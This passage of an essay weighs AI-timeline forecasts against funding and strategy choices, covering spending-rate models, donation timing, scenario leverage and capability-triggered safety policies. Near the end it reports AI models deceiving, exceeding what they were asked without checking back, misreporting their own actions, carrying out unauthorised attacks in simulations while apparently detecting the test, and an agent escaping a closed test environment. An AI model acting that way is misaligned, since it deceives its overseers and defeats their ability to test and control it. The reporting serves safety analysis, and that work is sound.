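| Hard | About 35% (+12%) | About 8% (+6%) | About 5–7% (+2%) |

Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should collectively spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3%.

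The date matters most when success is hard. If the median forecast is 2050, the funder does best to save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve. If the median is 2030, the funder has no time to save and does best to spend quickly, even though the chance of success stays low.

Most of the inputs are Cook's guesses. He wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." He later drew nearly all of them at random from wide ranges and looked for a spending rate that did well across the draws. The best fixed rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best schedule was about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, but these rates, all far below 35%, are probably the better guide for someone who doubts the inputs.

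Taken one at a time, a higher discount rate, more slowly diminishing returns and more starting money all favour spending faster. Slower growth in capital favours spending more slowly, though still faster than the 3% rate of 2022. With a tenth of the assumed money, the discounted chance of success falls from 32% to 9%, and with ten times as much it rises to 67%.

Cook and Corlouer also tried adding a "fire alarm", a moment shortly before AGI when the funder learns exactly when it will arrive. This is the firm forecast that people who wait hope for. An alarm that let the funder spend 10% of the remaining money over six months improved the result by 36%, and one that allowed 20% over a year improved it by 56%. But the alarm raised the best rate of spending beforehand, probably because they assumed that late money would achieve little by itself and that research and influence built up earlier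 would make it more effective.

The sizes of those two gains are unreliable because they depend on the unit of money. Lowering the exponent on $400 million makes the spending look less productive if the funder counts in millions (400) and more productive if she counts in billions (0.4). The main results don't have this problem because they include no alarm.

A second model in the same work gives more support to building first and acting later. In it, the funder has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, and can use it up on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. With a median date of 2040 or 2050, the best policy is to use up no more than about 3% of the stock a year at first. With a 2030 median, it is 5–10%. Money spent on training people counts as spending in the first model but as saving in the second, so the first model's high spending rates don't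 justify putting everything into work on today's AI systems.

### What correcting the date is worth

In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule…*, Cook used the same models to calculate the value of more accurate timelines. He compared a short timeline (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). The short one might be right if scaling is enough to reach AGI, and the medium one if AGI also needs difficult new insights, so comparing them comes close to measuring the value of knowing whether scaling will stall.

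His summary gives a gain of 40% for a funder who was almost certain of the medium forecast and switches to the short one, and 20% for the opposite correction. His worked figures show the larger gain in the other direction. They give the discounted chance of success for each schedule at medium difficulty:

| | Short forecast is right | Medium forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| Spend as if the short forecast is right | 21.3% | 12.7% |
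| Spend as if the medium forecast is right | 17.8% | 17.2% |

Correcting a mistaken belief in the medium forecast raises the chance from 17.8% to 21.3%, a relative gain of 20%. Correcting a mistaken belief in the short one raises it from 12.7% to 17.2%, a relative gain of 35%. The summary probably has the two reversed, since Cook's analysis also finds that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines gain the most. They have spent money early that would otherwise have grown.

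These gains apply to someone who was nearly certain of the wrong forecast. People who argue for waiting are usually unsure, so they gain less. If the two forecasts are equally likely, the schedule for the medium forecast gives an average 17.5% chance of success, slightly better than 17.0% for the other schedule. If the funder learned at once which forecast was right, the average would be about 19.3%. Perfect information would therefore raise the chance of success by at most about 10%, or 1.8 percentage points, and probably by less, because a compromise schedule may do better than either.

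Partial information is worth even less. Cook found little or no gain when a funder's confidence in one forecast changed by less than 10 percentage points, and very little even when it moved between 40% and 60%. In the earlier example of a possible stall, reaching the end of 2030 without transformative AI raised the chance of a stall only from 50% to 60%. By Cook's figures, a shift of that size would hardly change how fast a funder should spend.

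A firmer forecast would be worth more for a choice that depends more sharply on the date. In Cook's version with the growing stock, correcting a mistaken belief in short timelines produces a gain of 45%, because using up people and trust too early does more damage than spending money too early.

### The 2022 inputs, four years later

Cook and Corlouer's shortest forecast had a median eight years away. Ord's current median, 2038, is 12 years away. That falls between the first two columns of their table and implies spending roughly 12–30% a year at medium difficulty. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts are shorter than any in the table. Newer timelines therefore raise the best spending rate.

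The amount of money has changed even more. Cook and Corlouer assumed about $4 billion for AI safety, a share of the $32 billion they thought donors in the effective altruism movement had. More than half of the $32 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after they published. People who became rich from AI have since more than replaced his money. Dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruiting post from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. In the model, more money also favours spending faster.

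Actual spending has risen too. The donors listed in *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $550 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. If the available capital is between $20 billion and $60 billion, the 2026 figure is 3–9% of it. Funders may therefore already be following the advice to spend at least 5% a year, though not the advice for short timelines.

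However, a new shortage of grantmakers lowers the best rate of spending this year. Cook and Corlouer assumed that returns to spending diminish at a constant rate, but Coefficient Giving now has more money than its staff can investigate uses for. It expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that money would often otherwise stay in an account. One reader replied, though, that he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. The shortage also makes hiring and training grantmakers urgent, so it is a poor reason to wait for a better forecast.

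### Giving before an unknown deadline

*Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (Dickens, 2026) describes a simpler model, which Michael Dickens built to decide how fast to give away the money in his charitable fund. In the model, the donor's money stops mattering after a "singularity", and the donor would ideally give the same amount every year until then. Early gifts have more time to produce further benefits, while later gifts draw on better information, so a donor who can't tell which advantage matters more can reasonably spread the gifts evenly.

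If the singularity were certain to come in five years, the donor would give 20% of the starting sum each year, and if it were ten years away, 10%. With even odds of each, Dickens applies each rule to half the money. The donor then gives 15% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five, if there are any. In general, the share to give in year $T$ is

$$x_T=\sum_{t\ge T}\frac{p_t}{t}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the singularity comes in year $t$. With a median of seven years, the model gives about 20% in the first year and less each year after that.

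In this model, a donor who *knew* that the singularity was seven years away would give only 14% a year. Uncertainty about the date raises the first gift because an early date increases the yearly amount more than an equally likely late date reduces it.

Suppose there is an even chance that a stall moves the deadline from four years away to 30. The donor then gives about 14% a year for four years, and 1.7% a year after that if the stall has happened. A donor certain of the early deadline would give 25% a year, and one certain of the stall would give 3.3%. For the first four years, the unsure donor should therefore give at more than four times the rate of a donor certain of the stall.

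Dickens leaves out investment returns, the main issue in a larger dispute. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss why large donors might keep most of their money until AI is rapidly improving itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold by then, and that donors could buy AI labour instead of searching for scarce staff. They consider the case for saving much weaker for small donors.

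The value of a firmer forecast depends partly on how much research late spending would produce. By Cook and Corlouer's figures, 100 times the money would produce four times as much research if late spending had the same returns as early spending. They guessed, however, that the exponent relating research output to spending would fall to 0.05 after a fire alarm, because only a few people inside AI companies would have the necessary access. At that value, 100 times the money would produce only 26% more research. A donor who expects AI systems to do most safety research will find an exponent of 0.05 far too low. But MacAskill worries that philanthropy may depend on learning from the real world one step at a time, which no amount of AI labour could speed up.

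Other donors' money will grow as well. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, imagines someone whose $1 billion would be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If it grows tenfold, and the AI fortunes not yet given away grow tenfold too, the $10 billion will be about 1% of a trillion-dollar total. She also thinks new organisations need calendar time to find out what works and earn trust. According to her, MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give about 5% by the end of 2029, while she and her colleagues would give 30–50%. The 5% still includes some early giving, and MacAskill agrees that donors should pay now for things that will help them give well later.

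### Early and late scenarios

A decision to spend quickly doesn't settle which scenario to spend on. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) compared work that helps if roughly human-level AI comes "soon", within 20 years, with work that helps if it comes "later", in 20–70 years. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten. Under that assumption, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of total effort, so going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. An extra researcher therefore matters most if AI comes soon, because the total effort will be smaller.

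His first model gives the value of an extra unit of work on the soon problem ($S$) relative to the later one ($L$):

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{n(S)}{n(L)}\times\frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

The three ratios compare, in order, the probabilities of the two scenarios, how relevant today's work would be in each, and the total resources each problem would receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate them. The median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Although they thought the later scenario was between four and five times as likely, their estimates implied that extra work on the earlier one was about three times as valuable.

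The second model assumes that work attracts more work. If someone adds 1% to everything done so far on a problem, the total stays 1% higher until the deadline, so past effort ($h$) matters instead of future effort:

$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{h(L)}{h(S)}=0.22\times 3=0.66$$

Work on the later problem now comes out ahead by about half. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay somewhere between them. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and leaned weakly towards doing more for the soon case. The estimates varied widely, with those for the resource ratio running from 1.4 to 30, and using one person's figures instead of another's could reverse the answer.

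The probabilities from 2015 are clearly out of date. If the 20 years start at the end of 2026, Ord's forecast implies at least a 50% chance of "soon". The following 50 years get at most 40%, because he gives 10% to a wait of more than a century. The first ratio is then at least 1.25 instead of 0.22. With the other medians unchanged, work on the soon problem becomes at least 19 times as valuable in the first model and nearly four times in the second.

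The other medians have probably changed too. Most safety work since 2015 has concerned systems like today's, so the soon problem may no longer be the more neglected one. If it has received more than 1.25 times as much work as the later problem, the second model could favour the later problem again. That would be a reason to put some money into research that would still be useful if scaling stalled, and the funder could do so now without knowing whether it will.

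### What the models leave out

In these models the price of influence rises smoothly or not at all, but political opportunities come and go. *We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 post by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, argues that candidates and officials were settling their positions on AI that year, and that money arriving in 2028 could not buy the same chance to shape them. The writer's field would benefit from faster giving, but an election has a fixed date, and a funder who misses it can't make up for that by spending twice as much the following year. Other opportunities will come later, so funders have reason to spend some money now and keep some in reserve.

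The models also barely cover irreversible choices. In the invented example, the funder is stuck with whichever plan she starts. Suppose she could start the long-term plan and move some of her staff if transformative AI turned out to be close, raising that plan's result in the "soon" case from 2 to 3. At even odds, the plan's expected result would then be 7.5, the same as waiting, and any more flexibility would make it better than waiting. Waiting is therefore most valuable when a decision is hard to undo.

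Some harm is also irreversible, since later safety research can't undo a catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe to roughly 1% without delaying AI development by more than a year. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, AI would surpass top experts 18 months later, so with the permitted delay the regulator has 30 months. To meet the limit, safety research must by then have reduced the risk from the final system 57-fold, which would take at least 17 months even if the company used all its compute for safety. A company that did no safety research for the first 13 months could no longer comply. The model does allow for stronger AI making later research more productive, which would be a benefit of waiting. Gan took the figures from the AI Futures Project's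 judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

The largest omission for the question of scaling is that Cook's two forecasts differ only in their dates, whereas a stall would also change other inputs. If developers had to find a new method, research on language models would lose value faster than 3% a year. Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1–30% of this research would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. This is a reason to hold back some research money until it is clearer how the new systems will work.

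A stall could also shrink the money that was held back. Many donors now expected to fund AI safety have their wealth in AI companies. If a financial crash caused the stall, their savings would shrink just as the need for long-term funding grew. Their savings would be large if there were no stall, but they would have little time to spend them. Cook's random trials let capital shrink but don't link the losses to a stall. A donor saving for a stall would do better to hold something other than AI shares.

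## Which choices depend on the forecast

A company deciding whether to protect its models from thieves doesn't need to know when transformative AI will arrive, because thieves will want the models either way. A student deciding whether to start a five-year doctorate has more reason to care about the date. Premise 4, that the best strategy depends on the date, is therefore true of only some choices.

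| Kind of choice | Examples | What the forecast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Useful on any timeline | Securing models against theft, training people to test them, collecting reports of harm | How urgent the work is |
| Useful mainly if AI comes soon | Detailed plans that use today's techniques, close ties with today's leading companies | How much to spend on it |
| Useful mainly if AI comes late, but slow to build | A new research field, a safety community in China, support for candidates for junior office | Whether the work will be ready in time |
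| Tied to a capability | Stronger safeguards once a model can break into well-protected systems | How much warning people get |

### Useful on any timeline

Policies that produce evidence are among the clearest examples. In 2025, AI policy researchers proposed that governments encourage companies to test models before release. They also proposed that companies and outside testers disclose who paid for the tests and how much time and access the testers had. They wanted companies to publish more about their safety practices, and governments to track harm from models already in use, much as the United States collects reports of cyberattacks.

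Some of this work needs legal protection. To measure how easily criminals could misuse a model, independent researchers often have to get around its safeguards, which breaks the usual terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbour" for people who do this responsibly.

A government that starts collecting reports of harm in 2027 will have three years of them by 2030. If AI has stalled by then, the reports will show what existing systems do when very many people use them. If AI is still advancing, officials will have some evidence to act on and staff who know how to interpret it. The 2025 proposals also included stronger defences outside AI, such as controls on suppliers of materials for biological weapons, which would hinder even attackers who don't use AI.

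Some work aimed at an early date is also useful later. Forethought points out that research directed at short timelines builds a community of researchers, who can move to other problems if AI takes longer than expected.

### Hedging against an early date

Hedging means giving an outcome more resources than its probability alone would justify, because it would do great harm if nobody had prepared. In his Forethought essay, Ord recommends hedging against transformative AI arriving soon, when the world will be least ready. He thinks governments, civil society and academics do too little of this. People who already work on AI risk do a lot of it, and he suspects they may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date.

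People trained to test AI models remain useful if transformative AI comes late, but export controls on AI chips could do harm. The controls make it harder for China to get advanced chips now, but Ord points out that they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and that by 2035 it would have had 13 years to get good at making chips. He says the White House considered this when drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

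Premise 4 is strongest for policies like this one, which could help if transformative AI arrives in 2028 but backfire if it arrives in 2035. A firmer forecast would be valuable here, but a government that waited for one would lose most of the policy's benefit if transformative AI arrived early.

### Slow projects

Ord's example of a slow project is a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, publish it and let people read it. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only about 20%.

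A slow project is the better choice if its value times its chance of being ready in time exceeds the value of the quick alternative. On Ord's figures, the book has to be worth 1.25 times as much as the quick alternative. A slow project has to be worth more if timelines are shorter. In its November forecast, the AI Futures Project put the chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 as high as 65%. A five-year project would then have less than a 35% chance of being ready first, so it would have to be worth at least about three times as much as the alternative.

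Many slow projects might still qualify. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best, and guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. He once doubted there was time to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, but now meets people who work on those risks because they read it. Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage charitable giving, has more than 10,000 members. But these are two successes, and people whose books and organisations failed would probably report much lower returns.

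Ord also gives a reason to prefer quick work. Fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so an extra person achieves more today. He thinks this advantage sometimes matters more than the risk that a slow project finishes too late.

### Where effort does the most good

People choosing which scenario to work on need to know how likely each one is and how much good their work would do in it. Forethought's January 2026 note on short timelines calls the second factor "leverage" and compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

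If transformative AI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds it, in a world much like the present one. Safety funders are rich but can't spend most of their money well in time. If it arrives in 2035, perhaps after a slump in AI, systems at today's level will have had a decade to spread through the economy. The United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it. If it arrives in 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead, and safety researchers will have had 20 more years to learn.

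People sometimes argue that work on the earliest scenario has the most leverage, because AI is then more likely to take over and fewer people are trying to prevent it. Forethought accepts both points but adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. It separates two ways of having an impact:

$$\text{takeover impact}=\text{reduction in risk}\times\text{value of the future without a takeover}$$

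$$\text{trajectory impact}=\text{increase in that value}\times\text{chance of avoiding a takeover}$$

Two people estimated the value of the future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities. These were the chances that no tiny group seizes nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe does lasting damage, that enough of the people with power have good values, and that they don't then go wrong when they reflect on those values or bargain with others. The first person's figures were

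$$2027:\ 0.76\times0.97\times0.57\times0.50\approx0.21$$

$$2035:\ 0.80\times0.96\times0.65\times0.55\approx0.27$$

On these figures, the future is worth about 30% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than if it happens in 2027. The second person got 0.044 and 0.068, a difference of about 50%. The main reason was that a sudden, early transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Both also valued the 2035 scenario more than the 2045 one, by 55–90% according to the note, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to control more of the future by 2045. (The first person's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, whereas the note gives 0.14, so the upper figure should be about 75%.)

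Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario. To do as much good in the 2027 scenario, she would have to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points. If she also thinks the 2027 scenario is half as likely, she should work on it only if she could reduce the risk there by more than 2.6 to 3 points.

Forethought advises experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once to focus on the early scenario, where it thinks they plausibly have enough extra influence to justify doing so. It advises funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. With more time, they could build up organisations and perhaps use AI systems to do some of the work. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, Forethought tentatively recommends planning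 for even later dates. Their work matters only if AI doesn't take over, and Forethought thinks a takeover is less likely on long timelines.

Forethought says that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 scenario first. Its advice to researchers and funders is more reliable than these numbers, because it depends partly on how quickly a skilled person or a billion dollars can be put to good use. If that advice is right, a researcher and a funder with identical timelines should still choose different strategies.

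### Do people already know enough?

Some campaigners think better forecasts would hardly change what anyone should do. Elmore (2025), in *Enough about AI timelines*, argues that "we already know what we need to know", because the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close for at least two years. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. She thinks a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing. She has seen people abandon a project that would peak around 2029, spend months looking for a faster one, and settle on a worse project. They forget that a project can do good before it peaks, and that AI may arrive later than their median date.

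Dickens agreed with her. He thinks nobody will ever be confident about how AI will go, so people need plans that work even if their forecast is wrong. He considers an international slowdown the plan that works in the most scenarios. The earlier post *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* makes a milder case that better timelines are important but less useful than they first appear.

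A reader, tlevin, disagreed with Elmore and listed decisions that do depend on when transformative AI arrives. Campaigners need a different political strategy if the present US administration will make the most important choices about AI than if its successors will. The date also affects whether a young researcher should go to graduate school, when philanthropists should spend their money, and how much technical research on today's models is worth. Another reader gave the example of choosing which American party to specialise in. The more likely transformative AI is before January 2029, when the next presidential term begins, the stronger the case for knowing Republicans.

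People disagree even about when to campaign for a pause. One reader cited the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when AI is improving at tremendous speed and a pause would matter most. Elmore replied that campaigners can't time this well, and that the public needs to know the idea before an alarming incident makes it popular. Another reader added that politicians who win one fight usually gain influence for the next. Elmore has little reason to wait if she is right that campaigning builds influence, but the timing matters a great deal if campaigning uses influence up, as Shulman's argument implies.

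Elmore's argument is strongest for small revisions to the forecast. One participant in the discussion said that the policies needed against mass unemployment or an existential risk are the same whether it is five years away or seven. Todd thinks many people should reconsider plans they made before timelines shortened between 2022 and 2024, but he agreed that they shouldn't adjust those plans month by month. He also thought that building skills, organisations or movements could give people about ten times as much leverage, which would easily make up for the risk of being too late.

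A stall would be a much larger change. It could delay the median date for transformative AI by 20 years, long enough to affect who governs, which companies lead and what kind of AI needs to be made safe. Someone testing models for a government could carry on much as before, but a plan that depends on access to today's leading companies might need to be replaced.

### Rules tied to a capability

People who disagree about when AI will reach a certain capability can still agree on what to do when it does. A participant in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post about Anthropic's safety policy, quotes the usual form of such a commitment: if a model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and the company will delay the model if they aren't ready. People could agree to this whether they expect dangerous hacking ability in 2027 or 2040.

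OpenAI applied a rule of this kind in 2026. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, which requires stronger safeguards. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

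Four weeks later, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned October release, this time because of the model's behaviour rather than its abilities. It didn't need a forecast for transformative AI to make this decision. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), it did worse than its predecessor on tests of staying within its authority and of reporting what it had done.

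Withholding a model from customers doesn't make it safe inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, each with its own protections. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the company had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally and planned to keep building on the same base model. OpenAI has sometimes acted before release. It says it paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a closed test environment.

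A rule also depends on the tests and on who judges the results. On the day OpenAI confirmed it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so the results may not show how it would behave in real use. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but that governments should make such decisions, because companies have strong financial reasons to release their best models. After OpenAI's announcement, some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

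Competition can also lead a company to abandon a rule. Anthropic's earlier policy set capability levels with protections for each and committed the company to pause development if necessary, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy in February, saying the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. One executive said "unilateral commitments" made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

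OpenAI responded to this problem in November with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that all leading companies accept shared limits and that none pass the next limit without proof of adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This measure could miss gains from letting a model think for longer, as thresholds based on training compute did when OpenAI released o1.

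Even a well-enforced capability trigger won't help if the safeguard it requires hasn't been built. Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours, and the safeguard takes a year to develop. If time horizons double every seven months, developers have to start work when models reach about 300 hours. If they double every 3.6 months, developers have to start at about 100 hours, and a trigger set at 300 hours would leave them only six months. Developers can therefore set a trigger without predicting when models will become dangerous, but they still have to estimate how fast AI is improving. A stall would give them more time, but they can't count on one when they set the trigger.

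Capability triggers also help little with slow projects. If a country needs 200 experienced evaluators when a model reaches some threshold, it has to start training them years before the model gets there.

### What a stall would do to the safety effort

More time is the clearest benefit of a stall. Forethought notes that a delay from 2027 to 2035 or 2045 would bring another 8 to 18 years of progress in science, philosophy and security. It also expects AI to improve more slowly once research is fully automated, which would give governments more time to react. Whatever made AI harder to build would probably also make it harder to improve.

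But this assumes that people stay in the field. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the field's workers and donors, has grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be between two and six times as large after eight years. If a stall caused the safety field to shrink by 10% a year for four years and it then grew by 10% a year for four more, it would end up slightly smaller than it began.

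The AI safety field could well shrink after a stall. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that if an investment bubble bursts, people will dismiss warnings about superhuman AI as marketing, many funders and journalists will lose interest, and talented young people will choose other work. The post's reasons for suspecting a bubble have not held up well. It described language models as improving only slowly outside coding, and a reader replied that companies could still train models with 100 to 400 times more compute by around 2030. But its prediction about the field could be right whenever a crash comes. The field might lose more credibility now that prominent forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

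If AI capabilities stalled while AI products kept selling, safety organisations would lose urgency but could keep their donors, and politicians would find it easier to put off new laws. A market crash would also shrink donors' AI fortunes, and might push AI companies to cut their own safety teams at the same time.

A crash could also change which companies matter. A reader of *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expected Google to survive one in reasonable shape, hire researchers from failed rivals and take over their half-built data centres. If a company failed, safety researchers who had spent years earning its trust would lose much of their influence, while AI development continued elsewhere.

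Systems built after a stall might be harder to make safe. Forethought suggests that today's models could be unusually safe because they learn from human writing, which gives them a deep understanding of human values. It says a system trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would be much less likely to understand what people want. If developers turned to systems more like that, safety researchers would have more time but also more work to do.

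Several preparations for a crash are easy to make while interest and money are plentiful. Campaigners can base their public case on what AI systems already do, as *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* recommends, rather than on a predicted date for transformative AI. An argument based on the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, would still hold if 2030 passed without transformative AI. The post also recommends working with people who study present harms from AI, whose concerns would remain topical after a crash.

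It also recommends that, if language models fall short, researchers work out why. They would learn more by writing down now what they think could block progress and what they would expect to see if it did, because people tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were. Meanwhile, a few researchers could test which safety methods still work on small systems not trained on human text.

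Funders can promise grants for several years at a time, and organisations can keep a reserve large enough to survive a bad year. In advice published by Forethought, Ord says that people who may work in AI safety for longer than they expect should be less willing to compromise their values to please the current leaders of companies and governments. He also advises them to spend less time following the daily news about which company is ahead.
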